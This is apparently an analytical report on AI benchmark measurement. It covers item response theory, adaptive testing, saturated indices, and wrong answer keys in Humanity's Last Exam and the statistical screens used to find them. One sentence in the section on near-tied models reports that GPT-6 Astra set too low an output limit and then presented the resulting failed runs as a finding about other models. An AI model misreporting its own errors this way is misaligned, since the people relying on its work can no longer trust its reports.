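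The small panel also weakens the audit's evidence of leaked questions. The audit treats unusually high guessing floors as a warning that models saw the items in training. One psychology question about lost memories had a floor of 0.75, and its text is available online. A floor depends mainly on the weakest models, and this panel had four. If all four guessed blindly on four-option questions, at least three would be right on 5% of items, or about 700 in MMLU. High floors would therefore be common even if no question had leaked.

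Reading individual items is more informative. The audit's example of a very difficult item (value 1.73) requires a function that counts matching pairs of numbers. The tests printed with the question compare the result with the text "3" instead of the number 3. A model that counts correctly but returns a number fails, so the difficulty comes partly from an odd format. An item with a ceiling of 0.18 asks, in Chinese, what reaction occurs when a eutectic mixture reaches its eutectic temperature. A chemist might reply that it melts, name the reaction or describe the phases, and the marking program has to determine which of these matches the key.

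### GPQA Diamond's two rankings

GPQA Diamond had the lowest average discrimination of the 11 benchmarks but the highest average Fisher information. High discrimination adds information only when a model's ability is near an item's difficulty, and the strong models in the audit were far above the difficulty of the other benchmarks' items.

The average values in the table show the size of this effect. The calculation below uses one typical item each from MATH and GPQA Diamond, then repeats the GPQA Diamond calculation with the MATH item's discrimination. It is only approximate, since an average item does not behave exactly like the average of all items.

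| Item | Chance correct at ability 3 | Chance correct at ability 4 | Information at ability 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 60.3% | 62.6% | 0.0042 |
| MATH | 82.4% | 82.8% | 0.0004 |
| GPQA Diamond with MATH's discrimination | 63.8% | 64.3% | 0.0003 |

For a model of ability 3, the typical GPQA Diamond item is about 12 times as informative as the typical MATH item. If the GPQA Diamond item had MATH's higher discrimination, it would lose almost all of this advantage, so the advantage comes mainly from its lower discrimination and only a little from its greater difficulty.

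Zhou and colleagues attribute the low discrimination to a concentration of very hard items, since items at either extreme of difficulty tend to discriminate poorly. They rank the benchmarks overall by adding up each one's ranks on six properties, and GPQA Diamond comes fifth. The total is hard to interpret when the same feature of the items produces the worst rank on one property and the best on another.

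A high average also doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is informative as a whole, because information adds up over items. GPQA Diamond's 198 items supply about 0.28 units in total, and MMLU's 14,042 supply about 11.2. If the items were independent, the standard error of a strong model's ability would be 1.9 on GPQA Diamond and 0.3 on MMLU. MMLU's error is smaller because it has so many items, though each contributes almost nothing.

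### Selecting items by information

Using only the informative items might give the same precision with far fewer items. Zhou and colleagues tried this by choosing 400 or 1,000 items from the whole collection in several ways. They compared the resulting model rankings with a reference ranking that combined Chatbot Arena and OpenCompass Arena, two leaderboards based on people's preferences between models' answers.

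They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1. It is the difference between the number of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order and the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The table's last column gives the standard deviation of the strong models' scores in percentage points, calculated from the published variances.

| Items used | τ with weak models included | τ among strong models | Spread among strong models |
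|---|---|---|---|
| All 41,871 | 0.644 | 0.238 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 at random | 0.644 | 0.238 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 most discriminating | 0.600 | 0.381 | under 1 |
| 400 most informative | 0.689 | 0.714 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 most informative | 0.689 | 0.905 | 5.5 |

The most discriminating items on this panel, those with the steepest curves, failed to separate the strong models because every strong model got them right and every weak model got them wrong. The scores on these items imply that the strong group beat the weak group by roughly 90 points, but the variance within the strong group was zero to four decimal places.

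The result for the most informative items is striking, but it depends on very few models. Nearly all the τ values among strong models are odd multiples of 1/21, which implies 21 pairs of models, or seven models. The exception is 0.381, perhaps because of ties. With the weak models included, the values are multiples of 1/45, which implies ten models. The improvement from 0.238 to 0.905 means that 20 of the 21 pairs were in the reference order, up from 13. About 28% of random rankings of seven models would match the reference at least as well as the full collection did, and about 1 in 720 would match it at least as well as the 1,000 informative items did.

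Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the 0.905. A more serious objection is that the researchers chose the items using answers from the same models they then ranked. A fair test would involve choosing items with one set of models and ranking another. In tests of this kind by Bowyer and colleagues, items chosen using weaker models predicted stronger models' scores less accurately than random items did.

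The full collection also may not have had trouble separating the strong models. Their scores had a standard deviation of 3.2 points, and sampling error on 41,871 items is only about 0.2 points. With 1,000 informative items, the spread grew to 5.5 points, but the sampling error grew to as much as 1.6. The full collection separated the models very precisely, but its ranking differed from people's preferences.

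Which ranking of models is better depends on the claim it is meant to support. People who vote on chatbot answers may reward clarity or tone, so their ranking can legitimately differ from that of a benchmark of theorems and facts. Selecting items for information, like selecting them for discrimination, can also unbalance subject coverage.

### Adaptive testing

Adaptive testing goes further and gives each model its own selection of items. Hofmann and colleagues call their version Fluid Benchmarking. It needs a 2PL that someone has already fitted to other models' answers, and then works as follows:

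1. Give the model a starting item, which is the same for every model.
2. Estimate the model's ability from its answers so far, treating the item values as fixed.
3. Among the unused items, find the one with the highest Fisher information at that ability.
4. Give the model this item, and return to step 2.
5. Stop after a set number of items, or when the standard error of the ability is small enough.

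A correct answer usually leads to a harder item and a wrong one to an easier item. The choice also depends on discrimination. For a model with a current estimated ability of 1, an item of difficulty 1 and discrimination 1 provides 0.25 units of information, while an item of difficulty 2 and discrimination 2 provides 0.42. The program picks the second item even though its difficulty is further from the model's estimated ability. The final score is the estimated ability, because percentages correct aren't comparable when each model has answered different questions.

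Hofmann and colleagues fitted the item values using 102 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They then followed six other models, with 2.8 billion to 65 billion parameters, through their initial training, using 61 to 94 saved versions of each. They tested these versions on six benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC Challenge, for a total of 2,802 combinations of version and benchmark.

To measure validity, the researchers checked how well models' ranking on one benchmark predicted their ranking on another that tests a similar ability, as with ARC Challenge and MMLU. They calculated the average number of places between the predicted and actual ranks. To measure variance, they added up all the rises and falls in a model's score over training and divided the total by the score's net change. A perfectly steady climb gives about 1, and erratic scores give higher values. Lower is better for both measures.

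| Items per benchmark | Method | Rank distance | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Random items, percentage correct | 20.0 | 29.0 |
| 10 | Random items, IRT ability | 14.1 | 18.2 |
| 10 | Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 10.7 |
| 100 | Random items, percentage correct | 16.9 | 19.8 |
| 100 | Random items, IRT ability | 10.6 | 17.8 |
| 100 | Fluid Benchmarking | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| 500 | Random items, percentage correct | 9.1 | 10.2 |
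| 500 | Random items, IRT ability | 8.4 | 10.9 |
| 500 | Fluid Benchmarking | 8.3 | 4.9 |

The middle rows of each group show the effect of each part of the method. With 100 items, scoring by IRT ability accounts for most of the improvement in rank distance, and adaptive selection for most of the drop in variation. With 500 items, the method's advantage in rank distance nearly disappears, but its scores still vary only about half as much.

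Adaptive testing also tracked improvement on a nearly saturated benchmark. Over the last 30% of one model's training, its percentage score on 500 random HellaSwag items hardly improved, while its ability estimate from 500 adaptively chosen items kept rising. In another run, reaching a fixed level of precision took about 20 HellaSwag items at the start of training and more than 80 midway through. The method also tends to avoid mislabelled items. A session of 100 MMLU items included an average of 0.01 mislabelled items, compared with 0.75 in a random selection.

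These models were small and only partly trained, so many items were of suitable difficulty for them, but there may be none for a new frontier model. All items that no calibration model solved get the same top difficulty, so the program quickly reaches that group and cannot rank the items within it. Hofmann and colleagues recommend regularly refitting the item values with newer models. This restores the ordering among hard items, but if a new model answers all of them correctly, the benchmark needs harder questions.

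### Moving to a harder benchmark

When a benchmark saturates, benchmark makers usually replace it, as MMLU-Pro replaced MMLU. Tracking progress across the change requires converting old scores into new ones, which requires models tested on both benchmarks. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, derived such a conversion from six models with scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro.

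In percentages, the line relating the two scores had a slope of 1.31, so a 10-point difference on MMLU corresponded to about 13 points on MMLU-Pro. On a log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the slope was 0.98, close to the 1 expected if MMLU-Pro were simply harder by a fixed amount. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.79 to 1.16. Costa calculates that a study of six models could reliably detect a difference from 1 only if it was about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% difference would take about 23 models.

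The choice of scale can therefore change a conclusion about whether progress is speeding up. Benchmark makers can reduce this uncertainty by running a few dozen older models, spread over the whole range of scores, on the new test when it is released, because those models may not be available later.

### Near-tied models with different results at work

Combining many benchmarks is another way to separate strong models more clearly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, merges scores from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The top two models on the index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had nearly the same score. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, but on the hand-graded tasks Fable scored about 82% and Astra about 65%.

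In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a score is the share of requirements on a grading sheet that the work meets, and 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In that earlier round, in October, the previous versions of the same two models tied at 65%.

One explanation for the 17-point gap is that the index no longer discriminates between the top models, since saturation can hide a substantial difference in ability. Under the 1PL, a rise from 65% to 82% requires a 0.9-unit increase in ability. On a benchmark where the weaker model scores 98%, the same advantage would lift the stronger one only to 99.2%, a difference of about two questions on GPQA Diamond. Rescaling an index's results can stretch small differences near the ceiling, but it stretches the noise too.

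Epoch AI puts OpenAI's o3 at 147.1 on its index, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. If the intervals for the newest models are similar, a lead of one or two points may be due to chance. The index's leading score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so two points equals about seven weeks of progress.

But the benchmarks behind the index separated the October models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a 164. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks, while Fable led on software engineering by 167 to 164. These differences partly cancelled out in the overall score. If their successors differ in a similar way, their near-tie comes from averaging and would disappear under different subject weights.

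The other explanation is that Epoch's tasks measure something the benchmarks leave out. They include graphic design and research planning. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work than on work that needs judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the tested models. A benchmark with short, checkable answers gives a model few chances to make that kind of mistake.

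Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested current models on 206 professional tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and materials science. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, ahead of Fable 5.2, although they judged it weak at software engineering, as Lee's breakdown had found for its predecessor. The order of the two models evidently depends on the kind of work, which suggests that the missing ability is not skill at professional work in general.

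An earlier comparison also showed a small lead on the index alongside a large lead on freelance work. According to ProPakistani, Fable 5 was one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch's index. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 completed 15.8% of a set of 240 freelance projects to a professional standard, and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%. That is 38 projects against 15, too large a difference to be chance. The two results are not fully comparable, because the freelance test used the standard GPT-5.5 and the index comparison used the Pro version.

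The 17-point gap may be less certain than it looks. The October averages covered five categories of task. If the November averages also covered five, and the gap between the two models varies across categories with a standard deviation of more than about 14 points, the overall gap could be due to chance.

The evidence fits a difference in what the tests measure better than a general failure of the index to separate models. The index's component benchmarks still separated the October models, and the two sets of professional tasks from November rank the two models in opposite orders. Saturation may still have narrowed the gap on the index. Epoch could check by recomputing the index without the benchmarks on which both models score above 95%. If Fable 5.2 then moved clearly ahead, saturation would explain part of the near-tie. If the models stayed level, someone choosing between them for research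 work would learn more from a few graded samples of that work than from the index.

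## Wrong answer keys among the hardest questions

To separate the strongest models, a benchmark needs questions that some of those models fail. But a model can fail because the question is hard or because the answer key is wrong, and a marking program records a 0 either way. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, includes only questions that leading models had failed, and several teams have since re-checked its answers.

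### Building Humanity's Last Exam

Contributors wrote each question with an answer and a worked solution, then tested it on the leading models GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. They also tested questions without images on o1-mini and o1-preview. A question with an exact answer advanced only if every model failed it. For multiple-choice questions, the organisers allowed one model to answer correctly, since it might have guessed. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that passed.

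Reviewers with graduate degrees then chose questions to review from their own fields. Each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help its author make it precise and closed-ended. That left about 6,000 candidates, and organisers and expert reviewers approved 2,500 of them for the public set and others for a private set.

This process did not require a second person to solve each question. Phan and colleagues told reviewers that they did not have to fully verify a worked solution if that would take more than five minutes. Reviewers can notice a vague question in that time, but they can rarely check a graduate-level derivation. The organisers knew this was a weakness, and after the release they paid people to report errors.

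### Why filtering collects errors

The filter removes sound questions that models can solve, but it hardly ever removes a wrongly keyed one, because a model seldom arrives at the same wrong answer as the author. Let *e* be the share of submissions with a wrong key, *m* the chance that a model matches a wrong key, and *s* the chance that at least one model solves a sound question. By Bayes' rule, the share of wrong keys among the survivors is

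P(wrong key | survives) = e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)(1 − s)]

In this invented example, 5% of 10,000 submissions have a wrong answer key, and models match a wrong key 2% of the time.

| | Models solve 70% of sound questions | Models solve 90% of sound questions |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving sound questions | 2,850 | 950 |
| Surviving wrongly keyed questions | 490 | 490 |
| Share of survivors with a wrong key | 15% | 34% |

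The contributors are equally careful in both columns, so the share of wrong keys more than doubles only because stronger models remove more of the sound questions. If models matched wrong keys 10% of the time instead of 2%, the shares would still be 14% and 32%. Human review helps more. If reviewers caught half of the wrong keys and kept every sound question, the 34% share would fall to about 20%.

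By the exam's own figures, about 19% of attempts passed the filter. If 3% of attempts had a wrong key and models almost never gave the same wrong answer, about 16% of the questions that passed would have wrong keys. The true figure could be quite different, because one question may account for several attempts and reviewers later rejected many of the questions that passed. Still, a small error rate among contributors can produce a much larger one in the benchmark.

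Repeated attempts may also introduce errors. A contributor can revise a question that is too easy until the models fail, and ambiguous wording will make them fail as surely as a harder problem.

ImageNet-Hard, a collection of pictures that earlier image-recognition models had misclassified, provides a direct test of the argument. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) finds that, for the five most accurate models, 42% to 48% of the apparent errors were on pictures flagged as mislabelled. In part of the set, the judges who flagged many of these pictures missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found, so the true share may be higher.

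### The dispute over the error rate

In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI research agents, reported that published literature contradicted 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse combined human review with AI-backed analysis and counted misleading answers as well as incorrect ones. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions.

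The exam's makers reached lower figures. Before the release, they had students from leading American universities solve two samples of 200 questions in full. Organisers, authors and auditors then discussed each flagged error until they agreed. After removing or revising questions with similar faults, the makers estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. A later peer review found a rate of about 18% in biology, chemistry and health.

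Much of the gap between 18% and 29% comes from the counting rule. The makers' review used several experts per question. If one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, the review's figure would rise to 25%, just below the bottom of FutureHouse's range. The two checks also covered slightly different questions, since the makers' set included health questions.

The makers have a reasonable case for using several reviewers. In several of their audits, one reviewer confirmed the official answer using a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed. They add that some questions draw on a contributor's own experiments, whose results reviewers cannot confirm by searching the literature. Some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible of the listed options, while outside reviewers looked for an answer that would be correct without the list.

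But authors who take part in the discussion have a reason to defend questions that earned them co-authorship and perhaps a prize. An answer that only its author can confirm also makes a poor answer key, even if it is right, because when a model gives a different answer, nobody else can tell which one is wrong.

Physicists outside the organising team found an error rate close to the makers' overall estimate. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, closely reviewed 99 text-only physics questions that require several steps of reasoning. The official answer was incorrect or physically impossible in 16. Allowing for chance, that is consistent with an error rate of about 10% to 25% for questions of this kind.

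They also found questions with more than one defensible answer. One requires a calculation with Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a material to the number of cycles it survives. The official answer is based on a maximum of 10 million cycles, but 1 million is an equally standard choice. A model that uses 1 million gets no credit, even if its physics is correct.

Even at the lowest of these error rates, 15.4%, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 85%. A model could score higher only by matching wrong keys, perhaps because it saw them in training. The makers have announced an updated version, HLE-Rolling, for researchers to move to when models approach this limit.

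### HLE-Verified

In February 2026 a team from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, including members of the group that develops its Qwen models, published a check of all 2,500 questions. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, worked in two stages:

1. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately. Several leading models also made eight attempts at each question, and a program compared their answers with the key. In-house experts confirmed an item only if both the question and the answer appeared sound. This produced 668 confirmed items.
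2. For items that looked repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and models proposed others. In-house experts then chose or combined a final version, without changing what the question was meant to test. This produced 1,143 revised items.

The other 689 items remain uncertain. Some depend on unstated assumptions, some divided the experts, and some required knowledge the team lacked.

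The figure of 1,143 includes repairs to faulty worked solutions, which do not affect a model's score, so it is not a count of wrong answer keys. To measure how the repairs affected scores, the team tested eight models from 2025 and early 2026 on the text-only questions, averaging five runs. Their results table omits one of the eight, Alibaba's own Qwen3.5-Plus. In the table below, "corrected items" are those whose question or answer changed.

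| Model | All items, original | All items, revised | Corrected items, original | Corrected items, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
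| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Scores rose by about 8 to 12 points overall and by 30 to 40 points on the corrected items. If scores on the other items stayed the same, the ratio of the two gains implies that the team corrected about 26% of the text-only questions, or roughly 560. That share is close to the higher estimates of the error rate, but it includes questions with unclear wording or faulty notation as well as those with wrong keys.

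The repairs hardly affected the overall ranking. None of the seven models overtook another, although Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max had been tied. Some gaps shrank, such as the one between DeepSeek and Qwen, which fell from 5.1 points to 1.8. On the corrected items alone, GPT-5.2 replaced Claude Opus 4.6 as the leader. Its lead of 2.3 points could be due to chance with about 560 questions, so it does not show that GPT-5.2 is the better model.

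Once the answer keys were corrected, all seven models scored higher on these items than on the whole exam, as expected from the selection argument. Correctly keyed questions got into the exam because models could not solve them, but a wrong key let a question in whether or not it was hard. Many of the corrected questions turn out to be of ordinary difficulty.

The exam also measures calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. GPT-5.2's calibration error on the corrected items fell from 63 to 28 after the repairs. Much of its apparent overconfidence had been confidence in correct answers that the key marked wrong.

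### Errors by subject

Zhai and colleagues break down the faults by subject only for the 1,832 items they did not confirm in the first stage, so these percentages are not error rates for the whole exam.

Within this group, 36.8% of the answers in mathematics and 38.2% in biology and medicine were wrong. Almost all the rest were sound, and over 92% of the questions in both subjects were well posed. In chemistry, 67.3% of answers were sound, as were 65.1% in computer science. Notation errors made up 95% of the errors in the questions themselves among the revised computer science items, and 57% in chemistry, where a misplaced symbol can change the meaning.

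In physics, engineering, the humanities and the mixed category "other", fewer than 30% of the answers were confirmed as sound. Most of the rest were uncertain, and only a small share were shown to be wrong. One reason is that the repair stage covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so an engineering or history question that failed the first stage could not be repaired.

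Researchers who use only the confirmed and revised items therefore get a more reliable test that covers fewer subjects. The four groups with the most uncertain answers supplied about 31% of the original exam, and dropping the uncertain items gives mathematics, already the largest subject, even more weight in the average.

More specialised reviewers could probably settle many of these items. Yeadon and colleagues set aside 90 physics questions for their main study and had to drop only 11, some because they were inconsistent or had several defensible answers. They had already excluded multiple-choice questions and questions that tested factual recall, so their set may have been easier to settle. Even so, the result suggests that an "uncertain" label often reflects the limits of the reviewers' expertise more than a flaw in the question.

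### Repairs by a model developer

The company that rewrote the exam for HLE-Verified also has a model, Qwen, on the leaderboard, which raises a concern about favouritism. The tabulated scores show little sign of it, though they do not include Qwen3.5-Plus. Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points overall, a smaller gain than those of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek, Grok or Claude Opus 4.5, and it did not move up the ranking.

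A bias towards models in general is harder to rule out. Models attempted the questions, proposed repairs and audited the results, and the prompt for proposing repairs included earlier models' answers. Experts made the final decision, but an expert who sees several models agree may be inclined to accept their answer. That would raise every model's score and make the corrected items look easy for a reason unrelated to selection.

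One of the published repairs shows how this could happen. The question concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose words that a target model accepts or rejects. It asks what share of proposals the target should be expected to accept if both are the same model. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because graphics processors perform the two models' calculations differently, which introduces small numerical differences. The revised answer is exactly 1, the theoretical value. An engineer who has run this test might prefer the original answer, so the repair chooses a theoretical reading of the question as much as it corrects a fact.

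Other repairs are much less open to dispute. In one mathematics item, working out small cases directly showed that the official formula was wrong. In a biochemistry item, incorrect molecular masses made the problem impossible to solve, and the corrected masses identify a known lipid.

The scores also count against the idea that experts adopted the models' answers, since the models still failed about half of the corrected items. FutureHouse and the Durham-led physics team also found many wrong answers without using Alibaba's process. The evidence is strong that the exam contains a substantial number of wrong keys, but weaker that any particular correction is right. Specialists could test the corrections by solving a random sample of the revised items without seeing either key or any model's answer. If they agreed with the new keys much more often than with the old ones, the objection would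 be much weaker.

### Screening by correlations

Checking 2,500 expert-level questions by hand takes a lot of specialists' time. Statistical screens aim to reduce this work by using the response matrix to flag suspicious items. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the common practice of reporting a single average score for each model. If that average contains all the information the answers give about a model's ability, then the 1PL must describe those answers. Under the 1PL, a more able model has a better chance on every item, so the results on any two items should be positively correlated.

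The screen averages each item's correlations with the other items. It uses tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that an answer is right when a hidden continuous score passes a threshold, and estimates the correlation between two items' hidden scores. An expert then reviews the items with the lowest averages. This method extends the idea behind negative discrimination. Truong and colleagues also tested two alternative signals, one of which was item-total correlation.

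They applied the screen to nine benchmarks, with 40 to 91 models for each, and had people review the 50 most suspicious items from every benchmark. On the benchmark where the screen worked best, 42 of the 50 items were faulty, which gives the paper's headline precision of 84%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty, so it doesn't estimate how many items in the whole benchmark are faulty.

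The faults included ambiguous questions and marking errors as well as wrong keys. In one item from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the marking program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". In a check of 100 GSM8K items, about 30 had a fault. About 28 of those were marking errors, and only one was a wrong key. Rewriting the marking program would fix most of the faulty items without changing a question or an answer.

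Some science questions had a wrong answer key, and others had no correct option. Some college chemistry items in MMLU lost their correct option when someone cut the choices from five to four. The key for a clinical question marked as correct the claim that blood lactate falls during intense exercise, when it rises. In a Thai exam, text-recognition software misread the numeral seven as a three, which removed the right answer from the options.

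Humanity's Last Exam was not among the nine benchmarks, and little data on it has been published. Truong and colleagues recommend using at least 60 to 80 models from ten or more organisations. Stanford AIMS Lab hosts a response matrix for the exam with 19 models and 1,792 items, but only 39% of its cells are filled. Each item has about seven results on average, too few for a reliable correlation.

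### The forced-ceiling test

A more recent screen looks specifically for items on which stronger models agree less often with the key. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected 114 models' answers to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Their method uses the 4PL, whose ceiling *d* is the chance that an extremely able model gives the official answer:

1. Estimate each model's ability, using only items on which better models generally do better.
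2. Hold those abilities fixed and fit each item's curve with the ceiling forced to 1, so that the strongest models should always match the key.
3. Fit the curve again with the ceiling forced to 0, so that the strongest models should never match it.
4. Subtract the quality of the first fit (its average log-likelihood) from that of the second. A positive result means that agreement with the key falls as ability rises.

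With the ceiling at 0, the chance of matching the key falls from the floor *c* for weak models to 0 for strong ones. On a difficult but sound item, the chance rises instead, because weak models guess and strong models begin to succeed.

Ranking items by their freely estimated ceilings would have worked less well than Land and Bikel's forced comparison, because most of those estimates were almost exactly 1 and the software sometimes settled on a poor solution. One mislabelled item had an estimated ceiling of 0.73, which looks only mildly suspicious, but the forced comparison flagged it clearly.

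The test flagged 874 of the 19,164 items that remained after initial filtering. Its precision among the top 200 was 95%, leaving out items that the researchers labeled subjective, meaning that more than one answer is acceptable. If subjective items count as faults, 81% of the 874 items were faulty.

A much simpler method did nearly as well. Ranking items by how often the ten strongest models disagree with the key gave a precision of 91.5% in the top 200. The advantage of the forced-ceiling test also depends on having many models, as its precision in the top 100 shows:

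| Models in the panel | Forced-ceiling test | Disagreement of the ten strongest | Advantage of the forced-ceiling test, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98.0% | 89.0% | 9.0 |
| 57 | 97.0% | 88.0% | 9.0 |
| 29 | 90.0% | 86.2% | 3.8 |
| 15 | 85.2% | 84.7% | 0.5 |
| 7 | 71.0% | 75.0% | −4.0 |

Simple disagreement among all seven models did slightly better than curve fitting. A benchmark maker with a small panel can therefore skip the curve fitting and start by reading the items on which the best models' answers most often differ from the key.

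### Who labelled the errors

Calculating the 95% figure requires knowing which items were mislabelled, and nobody checked all 20,000 by hand. GPT-5.4 supplied the reference labels after reading the arguments that other strong models had given for the official answer and for the main alternative. This is partly circular. If strong models make the same mistake on an item, they will reject a correct key, the test will flag the item, and GPT-5.4 may repeat the mistake and confirm the flag.

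Land and Bikel removed GPT-5.4 from the panel of 114 and found almost the same ranking of items, so GPT-5.4's own answers did not drive the result. This check does not address errors that many models share. Land and Bikel also read the top flagged items themselves and found that GPT-5.4 had correctly identified many faults, though it sometimes defended a key when "subjective" would have been a better label.

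The evidence is weakest for expert-level science. Of the seven benchmarks, four test whether a model can pick the better of several responses, two cover mathematics, and only GPQA Diamond covers science. The researchers assumed that all of GPQA Diamond's keys were right because its questions are so hard to judge. The test flagged six of its 165 items, and they counted all six as false alarms. Some may be, since GPQA's wrong options are designed to be tempting. Chemists, physicists and biologists would have to solve the six questions to find out, so the test's precision on questions like those in Humanity's Last Exam is unknown.

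### Items the screens miss

Neither screen can assess an item that every model gets wrong, because its correlations are undefined. Land and Bikel removed 27 such items before fitting their curves and inspected them by hand. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very large share of the items would have had this problem at first, because the exam consisted of questions that the screening models had failed. The screens become useful only as later models answer some of the questions correctly, and the items that every model still gets wrong are the ones that most need a human check.

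On a small test, one person can read all of the hardest questions. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), researchers reviewed every question that at most one model had answered correctly in a set of 73 multiple-choice statistics questions. They found two with wrong answer keys, both from a high-school exam. The other reviewed questions were difficult, depended on an image or referred to another question.

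A wrong key can also go undetected if strong models give the same wrong answer. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) finds that larger image-recognition models reproduced systematic labelling errors more often than smaller ones. The forced-ceiling test assumes the opposite. Language models could also reproduce a benchmark's wrong answers if those answers leak into their training data. Land and Bikel found a possible case in Skywork-Reward V2, a model trained to score other models' responses. It matched 78% of the keys that their test had flagged on preference benchmarks, while similar models matched 38%. It may have been trained on overlapping data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks.

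A model's stated confidence is another clue to faulty questions, but it would not reveal a wrong answer key for a clear question, because the model never sees the key. When Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty questions in Humanity's Last Exam, models' average confidence rose by between 2 and 11 points. Unusually low confidence might therefore help to find missing information or contradictory wording.

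Reviewing only the questions that screens flag biases the corrections. Most flagged questions are ones where strong models' answers differ from the key, so nearly every correction raises those models' scores, while wrong keys that match the models' answers stay in place. Reviewing a random sample avoids this bias and gives an estimate of the overall error rate, which flagged questions alone cannot provide. For a hard benchmark, specialists could answer a few hundred randomly chosen questions without seeing the key, then use the screens to decide which of the remaining questions to review first.
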